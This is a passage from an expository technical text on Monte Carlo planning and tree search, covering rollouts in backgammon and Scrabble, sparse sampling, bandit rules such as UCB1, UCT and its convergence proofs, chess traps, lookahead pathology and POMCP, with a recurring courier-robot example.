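Simulation can improve an agent's choices even when the continuation policy is bad. A courier that chose both its route and its turn at random would be on time 47% of the time. Simulating that random courier and taking the route with the best average raises the figure to 60%. With accurate estimates, an agent that does this at every step never does worse than the policy it simulates. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, point out that the theory doesn't establish how large the improvement will be. They measured it in backgammon, using IBM supercomputers of the 1990s.

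Backgammon players call such a simulation a rollout. The program makes a candidate move, plays the rest of the game with random dice, using the same policy for both sides, and records the points won or lost. Tesauro and Galperin tested each player on about 800 positions and graded it by how many points per game its moves lost on average. The grades came from rollouts by TD-Gammon, a strong neural network that had learned by playing against itself.

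| Continuation policy | Loss per move without simulation | Loss per move with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Beginner-level network | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Weak intermediate network | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Similar network with a few expert features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| Small self-taught network, 11-step rollouts | 0.0152 | 0.0032 |
| TD-Gammon, 7-step rollouts | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |

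Simulation cut every player's losses per move, by a factor of 2.5 for the random player and 6.6 for TD-Gammon. But the random player with simulation still lost about twice as much per move as the beginner-level network without simulation. In full games against TD-Gammon playing without lookahead, the weak intermediate network lost 0.52 points per game on its own and 0.01 with simulation.

These improvements took a lot of computing. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and the best ones often differ by only 0.01 points. Tesauro and Galperin said each move needed 10,000 or more trials. That is a minimum, because every game is won by at least one point. In an even position, the standard error after 10,000 games is therefore at least 0.01, as large as the difference between the moves. Even after they dropped hopeless moves early, one decision took about a million moves by the underlying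 player.

TD-Gammon was too slow to play every trial to the end of the game, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped its rollouts after a few moves and used the network's estimate of the position reached. This shortens each trial, and fewer trials are needed because a few dice rolls add less noise than a whole game. But the estimate can be biased, and running more trials doesn't remove the bias. Tesauro and Galperin guessed that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 per move on the same test, which would make the results in the last two rows of the table superhuman. The two were suspicious of the bottom row because the test graded TD-Gammon against its own judgments.

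Brian Sheppard used the same method, which he called statistical lookahead, in his Scrabble program Maven, and tentatively claimed to have been the first to use it in a game. In Scrabble the opponent's tiles are hidden, so each trial has to deal the opponent a hand. Pena (1999), in *Scrabble*, reports that Maven favoured good hands, because strong players keep balanced tiles. Dealing hands uniformly would have made a wrong assumption about the opponent's earlier choices, much like the random turn at the junction.

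Maven's trials were also short, at two to four moves except near the end of the game. They could be short because Maven already evaluated positions well. It scored a move by adding the move's points to the value of the tiles left on the rack, and it learned the tile values in one day of playing against itself. According to Sheppard, this made Maven better than the human champions of the time even without simulation. In 1998 Maven beat Adam Logan, one of the world's top players, in an exhibition match at an AI conference.

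Sheppard used an exact search instead of simulation for the endgame, because once the bag is empty, each player can work out what the other holds and nothing is random any more. He replaced Maven's earlier method because it had been making serious mistakes, such as failing to block a good spot.

### Sampling without a continuation policy

A planner can also work out the best choice at every simulated step, as Sparse Sampling does, rather than assume how later choices will be made. At the courier's junction it would estimate the value of both turns and choose the left one, so its estimate for the bridge would be near 0.9.

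Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, explain why a fixed number of samples per action is enough, however many states the world has. A small sample is a poor picture of where an action might lead, but the planner needs only the average value of those places, and a small sample estimates that well. The errors also don't build up without limit. If sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$ at each level, and $\alpha_n$ is the error of an estimate that looks $n$ steps ahead, then

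$$\alpha_{n+1} = \gamma(\lambda + \alpha_n)$$

Each level adds a new error, while the discount $\gamma$ shrinks the old one. After $H$ levels the total error is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma) + \gamma^H V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The planner makes the first term small by drawing more samples and the second by looking further ahead.

The running time grows as $(kC)^H$, where $k$ is the number of actions, $C$ the number of samples for each and $H$ the depth. With 3 actions, 20 samples and 5 steps, $(kC)^H$ is about 778 million, while a thousand ordinary rollouts for each action would take only 15,000 simulated steps. The sample sizes in the theorem are far larger than 20. For 2 actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount of 0.9 and a loss of at most 0.1, the formulas give a depth of about 100 and more than 8 trillion samples per action at every node, so the size of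 the tree is a number with over 1,300 digits.

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce computation. The planner can sample less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to the square root of what it was. The planner can also merge identical states at the same depth. With $C = 20$, the bridge leads to 20 copies of the same junction, and merging them means the planner samples 40 turns in all instead of 40 from each copy, or 800. If the planner has a rough estimate of the values, it can use that instead of zero at the last level, as Tesauro and Galperin did with TD-Gammon.

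But no such trick helps in every problem. Kearns and colleagues describe a tree in which the agent turns left or right $H$ times and only one leaf, chosen at random, holds a reward. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so any planner that can only query a simulator has to try on the order of $2^H$ paths, or about a billion for 30 turns. Real problems usually contain more guidance, and designers can add some, for example with a shaping bonus.

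### Dividing the search budget

Flat Monte Carlo gives every action the same number of simulations. For the courier, a third of the simulations go to the hills, even when it is clear after the first few dozen that they are the worst route. Tesauro and Galperin stopped simulating a move once it was unlikely to turn out best. They also dropped moves so close in value to the best one so far that choosing between them hardly mattered.

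Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to win as much as possible in $n$ plays. Playing the machine that looks best earns money now, but trying another might reveal a better one. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule for this called UCB1. It plays each machine once, and after that always plays the machine with the highest value of

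$$\bar X_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar X_i$ is the average payout of machine $i$ so far, $n_i$ is how often the gambler has played it, and $t$ is the total number of plays. The square root is a bonus for machines with few plays, and its size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Substituting the bonus for $\varepsilon$ in that inequality gives $e^{-4\ln t}$, or $t^{-4}$, as a bound on the chance that a machine's average over $n_i$ plays underestimates its true mean payout by that much. The score is therefore rarely below the true mean. Because the logarithm keeps growing, a machine's bonus slowly rises while the gambler plays others, so the gambler never abandons a machine.

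For the courier, each route is a machine and each simulation is a play. Suppose the robot still turns at random in its simulations and has run 30 of them:

| Route | On time | Average | Bonus | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Main road | 7 of 12 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| Hills | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.40 |

The hills have the lowest average but the highest score, so the next simulation goes there. If that parcel is late, the hills' score falls to 1.28 and the following simulation goes to the main road. Unlike on-time rates, the scores can exceed 1, but only their order matters. Programmers often write the bonus as $c\sqrt{\ln t/n_i}$ and tune $c$, which is $\sqrt2$ here. A larger $c$ spreads the simulations more evenly.

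The usual measure of success in a bandit problem is cumulative regret, which is how much less the gambler expects to win than someone who always played the best machine. For $K$ machines whose best payout beats the second best by $\Delta$, Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives a bound for UCB1 of

$$\frac{8K}{\Delta}\ln n + 5K$$

With the courier's three routes and a gap of 0.1, that is at most about 2,800 extra late parcels in 100,000 simulations, compared with about 13,300 if the robot divides the simulations equally among the routes. At 1,000 simulations the bound is about 1,670, more than the number of simulations, so it gives no useful guarantee.

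### The quality of the final choice

However, a late parcel in a simulation does the courier no harm. Only the route it finally takes matters, so the right measure is simple regret, the expected difference in value between the best action and the chosen one. With 100 simulations per route, the courier chooses the bridge instead of the main road about 8% of the time. The bridge's simulated value is 0.1 lower, so the simple regret is about 0.008.

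Tolpin and Shimony (2014), in *Doing Better Than UCT*, argue that UCB1 is the wrong rule for search because it soon spends nearly all its simulations on the action that looks best. Measuring that action's value more precisely does little to show whether another action is better. They compare UCB1 with a rule that gives half of the simulations to the action that currently looks best and spreads the rest among the others. Their upper bound on simple regret shrinks exponentially with the number of simulations under this rule, but only polynomially under UCB1.

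Comparing two upper bounds can't prove that one rule is better, because either bound could be loose. Tolpin and Shimony also ran experiments, averaging over 10,000 runs on random problems with 32 actions. The half-and-half rule led to the best choices when there were few simulations. With many simulations, the best rule was a version of UCB1 that replaces the logarithm with a square root, so it keeps testing the other actions for longer. The evidence favours these two rules over UCB1 when the agent needs only one good action. UCB1 is still useful deeper in a search, where the aim is to estimate how well the agent will do. UCT, the standard tree search, applies UCB1 at every node.

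*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced Sequential Halving, which is designed for choosing one action once the simulations are finished. The agent splits its simulation budget into equal rounds. In each round it divides the simulations equally among the remaining actions, then drops the worse half. With 8 actions and 240 simulations, there are three rounds of 80. The agent runs 10 simulations for each of the 8 actions, then 20 for each of the best 4, then 40 for each of the last 2. The last two actions get 70 simulations each, compared with 30 under an equal split. The method has no constant to tune, but the agent has to know its budget in advance, and an unlucky first round can permanently eliminate the best action.

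Karnin and colleagues proved that their methods come within a doubly logarithmic factor of the best possible. Such a factor is the logarithm of a logarithm, which is below 3 even for a million. Their methods also beat the earlier ones in experiments, by a wider margin on larger problems.

An agent can also fix the confidence it wants and let the number of simulations vary. Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search*, do this for a yes-or-no question, whether the value of a position reaches a given threshold. Their algorithm samples until it can answer correctly with a chosen probability. The cost depends heavily on how close the value is to the threshold. By their formula, it takes at least about 80 simulations on average to show with 95% confidence that a route with an on-time rate of 0.9 beats 0.8. If the true rate is 0.81,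 it takes about 9,500. (The formula is exact only in the limit of very high confidence, so these figures are rough.)

### Rare disasters

All of these methods estimate an action's value only from outcomes that occur in the simulations. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in each simulation, the probability that it never happens in 100 simulations is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. A 95% chance of it happening at least once requires about 3,000 simulations.

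That matters most when the rare event is very bad. Suppose crossing the bridge and turning left carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring a cyclist, which again scores −100 against 1 for an on-time delivery. The plan's true value is then about $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. About 90% of sets of 100 simulations contain no injury and give an estimate of about 0.9. The other 10% give an estimate of about −0.1 or lower. The estimates average 0.8 over many sets, but hardly any single estimate is close to that. The scores now span 101 points instead of 1, which multiplies the number of simulations required by Hoeffding's inequality by $101^2$. The robot would need about 7.5 million simulations, instead of 738, to be within 0.05.

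The designers can reduce the number of simulations they need by making the disaster more common in the simulator and correcting for it afterwards. For example, if an injury would normally occur in one simulation in 1,000, they can raise the rate to one in 10 and count each simulation with an injury a hundredth as much in the average. The expected contribution of injuries stays the same, and 100 simulations will almost always include at least one. This technique, called importance sampling, works only if the designers know which disaster to look for.

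Risk-aware search changes how the agent scores the outcomes that it does see. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace the average cost of an action with the entropic risk measure. For a random cost $z$ it is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta z}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is close to 0, the measure is almost the ordinary average. As $\beta$ grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest costs. For a gamble with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a cost of 1, and no cost otherwise, the average cost is 0.001. The measure is 0.0017 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.72 at $\beta = 25$, so an agent using $\beta = 25$ would accept a certain cost of 0.7 to avoid the gamble.

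In a test, the method chose actions for a simulated robot that packs groceries into bags, where a bad choice can crush fragile items or spill a liquid. Over 500 episodes with 5,000 search iterations per decision, the robot caused 40 accidents at $\beta = 1$ and 7 at $\beta = 25$. An earlier risk-aware method, adapted for comparison, caused 40 and 5, so the reduction seems to come from giving bad outcomes more weight and not from the details of the new algorithm. Unlike the earlier method, the new algorithm has a proof that its estimates converge to the right answer.

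The error bound is much looser for cautious agents because it contains a factor of $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ is the largest cost. With $R = 1$, that factor is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $\beta = 25$. The grocery robot still did well at $\beta = 25$, but the bound is too loose to explain why.

None of this helps with a disaster that never appears in the simulations, because Santos and colleagues estimate the risk entirely from sampled costs. If 100 simulations all have a cost of 0, the estimated risk is 0 at every value of $\beta$. If one of them has a cost of 1, the estimate at $\beta = 25$ is 0.82. Caution therefore makes the agent react more strongly to a disaster it has seen but doesn't change the 90% chance of missing it. The grocery experiment didn't test this problem, because it had 40 accidents in 500 episodes, or about one in every 12, and thousands of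 simulations will include many accidents at that rate.

If the disaster never occurs in $n$ simulations, the designers can be 95% confident that its rate in the simulator is below about $3/n$. After a hundred such simulations, the chance of injuring a cyclist could still be as high as 3%. At −100 points per injury, that would lower the plan's average score by 3 points per trip, more than any on-time delivery is worth. The designers could reduce the plan's estimated value to account for that possibility until the robot has run more simulations. But if the simulator contains no cyclists, no run will ever injure one, and the limit will keep falling however dangerous the plan is on real roads.

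## Growing a search tree

Flat Monte Carlo uses a fixed rule for every choice after the first in a simulation, which is why the courier robot undervalued the bridge. Monte Carlo tree search gradually replaces the fixed rule. It stores the situations its simulations pass through, keeps a score for each action available there, and uses those scores to choose better actions in later simulations.

Two papers from 2006 gave the method its present form. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* described the algorithm behind Crazy Stone, his program for 9-by-9 Go. Some earlier programs grew a tree in stages and cut the worst-looking moves after each stage, so an unlucky estimate could permanently remove a good move. Crazy Stone updates the tree after every simulation and always leaves each move some chance of being tried again.

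In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári treated the choice of action at each node as a separate bandit problem and used UCB1 to make it. They called the algorithm UCT ("UCB applied to trees") and claimed that it converges to the best action. Chang and colleagues had already used confidence bounds in a sampled tree, but their algorithm didn't store its estimates, so it couldn't reuse them when it reached the same state again.

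### One simulation, step by step

Each node of the tree stands for a state $s$. It stores $N(s)$, the number of choices that simulations have made there, and for each action a count $N(s,a)$ and a total return $W(s,a)$. The estimated value of the action is $Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a)$. Every simulation then has four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, which is the agent's present state, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest UCB1 score until it reaches a state outside the tree.
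2. Expansion: it adds that state to the tree as a new node.
3. Simulation: it continues from the new node with a simple policy, often a random one, until the task ends.
4. Backing up: it adds the return to the totals of every action it took inside the tree and raises their counts by one.

The whole algorithm fits in a few lines:

```
function UCT(root, budget):
    add root to the tree
    repeat budget times:
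        SIMULATE(root)
    return the action a with the largest N(root, a)

function SIMULATE(s):
    if the task ends in s: return 0
    if s is not in the tree:
        add s, with all its counts and totals at 0
        return ROLLOUT(s)
    if s has an untried action: a = an untried action
    else: a = the action with the largest
              W(s,a)/N(s,a) + c * sqrt(ln N(s) / N(s,a))
    draw the next state s2 and the reward r from the world model
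    G = r + discount * SIMULATE(s2)
    N(s) = N(s) + 1
    N(s,a) = N(s,a) + 1
    W(s,a) = W(s,a) + G
    return G
```

ROLLOUT continues the simulation with the simple policy and returns the discounted sum of rewards. In a two-player game, the program reverses the sign of the values at the opponent's nodes, so the simulated opponent picks the moves worst for the agent.

Some programs collect a few random visits at a node before they start using the scores. Crazy Stone collects 81, the number of points on its board. Suppose the courier program collects 12 at the junction, with six turning left and six turning right. The bridge's expected average is $0.1 + 0.8x$, where $x$ is the share of simulations that turn left, so after these 12 visits it is 0.5. The left turn now has the higher score, so the next four simulations all turn left and $x$ rises to 10/16, or 0.625. This brings the bridge's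 expected average to 0.6, equal to the main road's, and the next left turn puts the bridge ahead.

The right turn still gets an occasional try, because its bonus grows while the search ignores it. If UCB1 makes every choice at the junction and both turns' averages stay at their true values, the counts develop like this:

| Visits to the junction | Right turns | Average for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
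| 10 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.887 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 0.898 |

The same thing happens at the depot. Out of 1,000 simulations, UCT sends about 890 over the bridge, 80 along the main road and 30 over the hills, while flat Monte Carlo would send about 333 along each route.

When the budget runs out, the agent has to pick one action. Kocsis and Szepesvári pick the one with the highest average, but many programs pick the one with the most visits, as in the code above. Suppose one action averages 0.62 over 500 simulations and another averages 0.65 over 20. The standard error of the second average is about 0.11, so its lead could easily be due to chance, and choosing by visits selects the first action instead. But visit counts can be out of date, for example if the search has only just found a flaw in the most-visited action. Some programs therefore keep searching until the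 same action has both the highest average and the most visits.

### Averages and maxima

The bridge's true value is 0.9, but its average stays slightly lower because the average includes every exploratory right turn. The search could instead pass the value of the best turn found so far up the tree. Coulom compared the two methods on 1,500 Go positions by measuring how far each estimate was from the value after twice as many simulations. With 128 simulations, the average was too low by 3.3 points of Go score and the maximum was too high by 37. When a position has dozens of moves with noisy estimates, the highest estimate usually belongs to a move whose simulations happened to go well. The maximum became more accurate than the average only at around 65,000 simulations.

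Crazy Stone uses a mixture of the average and the maximum that moves towards the maximum as simulations accumulate. The mixture did at least as well as either one alone at every simulation budget, but it had an advantage because Coulom also used it to calculate the reference values.

Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, get a similar effect with a power mean, which has a single setting $p$:

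$$V(s) = \Big(\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\, Q(s,a)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. At the junction with $x = 0.625$, it gives 0.60 for $p = 1$, 0.71 for $p = 2$ and 0.80 for $p = 4$. Dam and colleagues report better and faster planning than UCT on standard test problems.

### What the convergence proofs cover

UCB1's bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent scores with a fixed mean. Scores at the leaves of a tree can meet both assumptions, but the bridge's scores at the depot don't. Their mean drifts from 0.5 towards 0.9 as the choices at the junction improve, and each choice depends on the results of earlier simulations.

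Kocsis and Szepesvári knew about the drift and argued that the averages still settle quickly enough. Their main theorem is that the error in the root's estimated value shrinks like $\log n / n$ after $n$ simulations, and that the chance of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as a power of $n$. Their experiments broadly supported this. In artificial games lasting $D$ moves, with $B$ options at each position, UCT found the right move after roughly $B^{D/2}$ simulations. For $B = 2$ and $D = 20$, that is about a thousand simulations in a game with about a million possible endings. With uniform sampling, the error rate levelled off while it was still substantial. UCT also needed far fewer samples than two other planners to steer a simulated sailboat through changing winds.

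However, *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) showed that the proof is incomplete. One of its lemmas requires a kind of independence that simulations in a tree don't have. The proof also requires large errors to be exponentially unlikely, but earlier work had found that even in an ordinary bandit problem, the chance of a large error in UCB1's total score falls only as a power of the error's size.

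Shah and colleagues designed a bonus for that weaker guarantee. Suppose that after $s$ tries of an action, its average $\bar X_s$ and long-run value $\mu$ satisfy

$$P\big(|\bar X_s - \mu| \ge s^{\eta-1} z\big) \le \frac{\beta}{z^{\xi}}$$

for constants $\beta$, $\xi$ and $\eta$. A bonus is reliable if the chance of a larger error is at most $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of visits to the node and $\alpha$ is another constant. Setting $\beta/z^\xi = t^{-\alpha}$ gives $z = \beta^{1/\xi}t^{\alpha/\xi}$, so the bonus has to be $\beta^{1/\xi}\,t^{\alpha/\xi}\,s^{\eta-1}$. It now grows as a power of $t$ instead of a logarithm. With the values that Shah and colleagues choose, it is proportional to $t^{1/4}/\sqrt{s}$.

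This makes the search explore much more. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the courier turns right about 120 times in 10,000 visits to the junction, compared with 26 under UCB1. The extra exploration lets Shah and colleagues prove that the sampling error in the value shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which is slower than the rate claimed in 2006. Dam and colleagues' convergence proof for the power mean adapts the lemma that Shah and colleagues fault, so it needs the same correction.

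The original UCT's logarithmic bonus also grows without limit, so the algorithm eventually returns to every action. The flaw in the proof doesn't show that it settles on wrong answers.

The courier needs a result that covers chance, since the same road can be clear one day and blocked the next. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to actions with random outcomes, provided that the probabilities stay fixed. It splits each action into two stages, the agent's choice and then the random outcome, and shows that the guarantee holds for both. In tests on FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent can slip on ice, the error became smaller and less variable with more simulations, but the measurements cover only one square next to the goal and ten random seeds. Calculating how many simulations a task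 needs also requires an estimate of the gap between the best action and the second best, which an agent rarely has.

### A good branch behind poor ones

A search that converges can still take far too long. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) built a tree that shows how long it can take. The agent makes up to $D$ decisions, each time choosing to leave or continue. With $D = 20$, leaving at the first decision gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing every time gives a reward of 1. Nothing is random, and the search tries leaving first at each node.

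Until the search finds the reward of 1, continuing always looks worse than leaving by at least $1/D$, or 0.05. It therefore continues only when the bonus makes up the difference. If a node has had $n$ visits and its parent $p$, that requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge e^{\,n/(2D^2)} = e^{\,n/800}$$

The parent also needs more than twice as many visits as the node, because the worse-looking action is tried only if it has had fewer visits than the other. Counting back from the last decision, the visits at least double at each level and reach 8,191 after twelve levels. Beyond that point, the exponential requirement is larger than the doubling. The next level up needs about 28,000 visits, the one above that about $10^{15}$, and the one above that a number with more than 800 billion digits. There are still four levels to go before the root.

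Coquelin and Munos also analyse a bonus of $\sqrt{\sqrt p/n}$, which makes the search explore more, and give a minimum of $10^{156837}$ simulations for the same depth. That figure is wrong because their calculation squares the visit counts at each level but doesn't correctly square the factor of $D^4$. The required number still grows doubly exponentially in deep trees. Shah and colleagues later proved that search converges with a bonus of the same form, apart from the constants, so a proof of convergence doesn't rule out needing an impossibly large number of simulations.

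A designer would not see the problem in the search's statistics, because the average settles near 0.95. In this tree the agent loses only 0.05 by leaving at once, but in another tree the gap between the hidden reward and the visible one could be much larger.

Coquelin and Munos propose a larger bonus near the root, where estimates take longest to settle. The larger bonus avoids the worst case, but for a depth of 20 it multiplies the root bonus by about 77 million. The search then samples both actions almost equally for a very long time, even if one is obviously bad.

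### Traps in chess

UCT works well in Go but poorly in chess. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman found that even with a good function for evaluating positions, UCT played chess worse than a shallow minimax search, which checks the possible sequences of moves to a fixed depth and assumes the best reply each time. They concluded that UCT's different performance in the two games is probably due more to the structure of the games than to a lack of good evaluation functions.

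Chess has many traps, positions where the opponent can force a win within a few moves. Suppose each side has 30 legal moves, and one of the opponent's replies wins if followed up correctly. A minimax search three moves deep covers at most 27,000 sequences and will find the win if it falls within that depth. UCT starts by sampling random continuations, most of which miss the correct follow-up, so the winning reply looks ordinary and gets few simulations. UCT may then give the trapped player an average score of 0.7 when the true value of the position is 0.

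The failure shows up as a high, steady estimate that collapses soon after the opponent replies. Ramanujan and his colleagues found what they call soft traps throughout grandmaster games. Go has deep tactics too, and Coulom reports that they caused most of Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go, a conventional program that found them easily. Crazy Stone won its games by evaluating the whole board better.

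### When more search makes the choice worse

More simulations eventually get a player out of a trap, but in some games they make its decisions worse. Researchers discovered this problem in minimax search in the 1980s and called it lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked for it in UCT, using artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. In a winning position, at least one move keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate.

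For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. With a critical rate of 1, so that every position has only one good move, larger budgets led to worse decisions whatever the exploration constant, number of moves or evaluation function. With a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored a lot. With a rate of 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

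Averaging explains much of the effect. Let $q$ be the critical rate and $b$ the number of moves in each position. Right after a winning move, all of the positions are won, and right after a losing move, none are. Each further level down the tree multiplies the difference between those two shares by

$$k = 1 - q\Big(1 - \frac1b\Big)$$

With $q = 1$ and $b = 2$, the difference halves at every level and is about 0.001 after ten. A search that expands evenly has most of its nodes at the deepest levels, so its averages for the two moves become nearly equal, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. A small tree avoids this because most of its nodes are close to the move being chosen.

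Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT fails in this way when the exploration constant $c$ is large enough. For 1,000 simulations, however, the theorem requires a $c$ of about 8,500, and the usual value is $\sqrt2$, so the evidence for ordinary settings comes from the experiments. The experiments also conflict with the advice to fix a slow search by exploring more, because extra exploration spreads the tree out.

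It isn't clear how often more search makes UCT's decisions worse in real games. Using the chess program Stockfish to judge positions, Nguyen and Ramanujan found critical rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled. But the rate varies during a chess game, whereas it is constant in their artificial games, and UCT showed few signs of pathology in an older family of artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the search budget before using UCT for a new task. In Coulom's tests, Crazy Stone played better with more time, winning 25 percent of its games against GNU Go with 4 minutes per game, 32 percent with 8 minutes and 36 percent with 16.

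### Planning when the state is hidden

So far the courier robot has always known where it is and which roads are open. Suppose that one of the two roads after the junction is flooded, each with probability 0.5, and that the robot can't see which. The open road gives a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and the flooded one 0.1. If the robot plans for each case separately, it finds a route worth 0.9 both times and concludes that the bridge is worth 0.9. But at the junction it would have to guess, so the bridge is worth only 0.5 and the main road is better.

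POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, avoids this mistake. Each node of its tree represents a history of actions and observations instead of a state. Every simulation starts by drawing a state from the agent's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state, and then proceeds as in UCT. Simulations with a flooded left road and those with a flooded right road reach the same junction node, because the robot has seen the same things in both. Their results are therefore combined, and each turn averages 0.5.

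If a radio report at the junction always reveals which road is open, the two possible reports lead to different nodes. The robot can turn left after one and right after the other, so the bridge is again worth 0.9, and the search accounts for the value of the information without a special rule.

POMCP also uses simulations to update its belief. Suppose the robot hears a report, of a kind that is correct 80 percent of the time, that the left road is flooded. Of 1,000 sampled states, half have a flooded left road. The simulator produces that report for about 400 of those 500 and for about 100 of the others. The robot keeps the samples that produced the report and discards the rest, which gives a belief of 0.8 that the left road is flooded. Turning right is then worth $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. POMCP needs only a simulator, not an explicit table of probabilities, so Silver and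 Veness could apply it to a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states.

The samples can run out if the robot observes something that rarely happened in its simulations. POMCP reduces this risk by adding slightly altered copies of the remaining samples. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the power mean also outperforms POMCP on standard hidden-state problems.

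### Learning the model as well

POMCP needs a prewritten simulator. In 2011 Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that starts without one. It is a computable approximation to AIXI that replaces AIXI's weighted programs with a much smaller class of models and its full search with a version of UCT.

The models come from context tree weighting, a method from data compression. The agent writes its observations and rewards as bits and predicts each bit from the bits just before it, called its context. If a context has been followed by $m_0$ zeros and $m_1$ ones, the estimated probability of a one is $(m_1 + \tfrac12)/(m_0 + m_1 + 1)$. After one zero and eight ones, for example, it is 0.85.

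The agent doesn't know how many earlier bits matter, so it averages over the possibilities. At each node of the context tree, it combines the probability of the data under two assumptions:

$$P_w = \tfrac12 P_{\text{here}} + \tfrac12\, P_w^{(0)} P_w^{(1)}$$

The first term covers the case where looking further back doesn't improve the prediction. The second splits the data by the next older bit and applies the same rule to each part. This recursion averages over an enormous number of models, giving more weight to simpler ones, and the computation for each new bit grows only in proportion to the length of the context.

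To plan, the agent draws imagined observations and rewards from this mixture and grows a tree of histories, as POMCP does. The agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker), and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, without being told the rules. It also learned to navigate small mazes. Its hardest test was a version of Pac-Man that showed it only part of the maze. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth catching.

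These games are far simpler than the environments AIXI could handle in theory. The agent also can't represent a rule that depends on something older than its context, however much experience it gets. If a ghost's behaviour depends on an older event, the agent can at best learn how the ghost behaves on average.

### Choosing the settings

The exploration constant $c$ has to suit the range of possible returns, and $\sqrt2$ is meant for returns between 0 and 1. In the sailing problem, Kocsis and Szepesvári multiplied the bonus by 10, using 10 as a bound on the total reward. If the courier uses $\sqrt2$ when an injured cyclist scores −100, a single injury in the first 10 simulations of the bridge brings its average down to about −9. The search then wouldn't return to the bridge for more than $10^{200}$ simulations, even if an injury happens only once in 1,000 trips. Multiplying $c$ by 101 to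 match the new range fixes that, but then the search divides its simulations almost equally among the actions for a long time. Designers usually try several values on sample problems.

The search also needs a limit on how far each simulation runs. Dam, Klink and colleagues stop a rollout once the cumulative discount falls below a small cutoff. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a cutoff of 0.01, that takes 459 steps. A program can stop sooner if a neural network estimates the value of the state the rollout has reached, as in Tesauro and Galperin's shortened rollouts. Neural networks can also suggest which actions to try first.

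UCT can stop after any simulation and still return an action, so the budget can be the time available, but it may not use that time well. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for an agent that plans one decision at a time. Tolpin and Shimony's objection to UCB1 applies at the root, where only the final choice matters. Coulom suggested in 2006 that programs use a different rule at the root from the one deeper in the tree, where they estimate values.

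After the agent acts, it can keep the part of the tree below its new state. If the courier has run 1,000 simulations at the depot and then crosses the bridge, it already has about 890 simulations from the junction, and all but 16 of them turned left. The agent can reuse fewer simulations when actions have many possible outcomes. If the bridge led to ten equally likely traffic situations, only about 89 of those simulations would apply to the one the courier meets. The results also depend on the world model used to produce them, so if the courier learns at the junction that the left road has closed, it should discard them and search again.

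## Guiding tree search with neural networks and language models

UCT tries every action at a node once before repeating any. On an empty 19-by-19 Go board, that takes 361 simulations, and each of the 361 resulting positions has 360 possible replies. Human experts consider only a few moves and can often tell who is winning long before the game ends.

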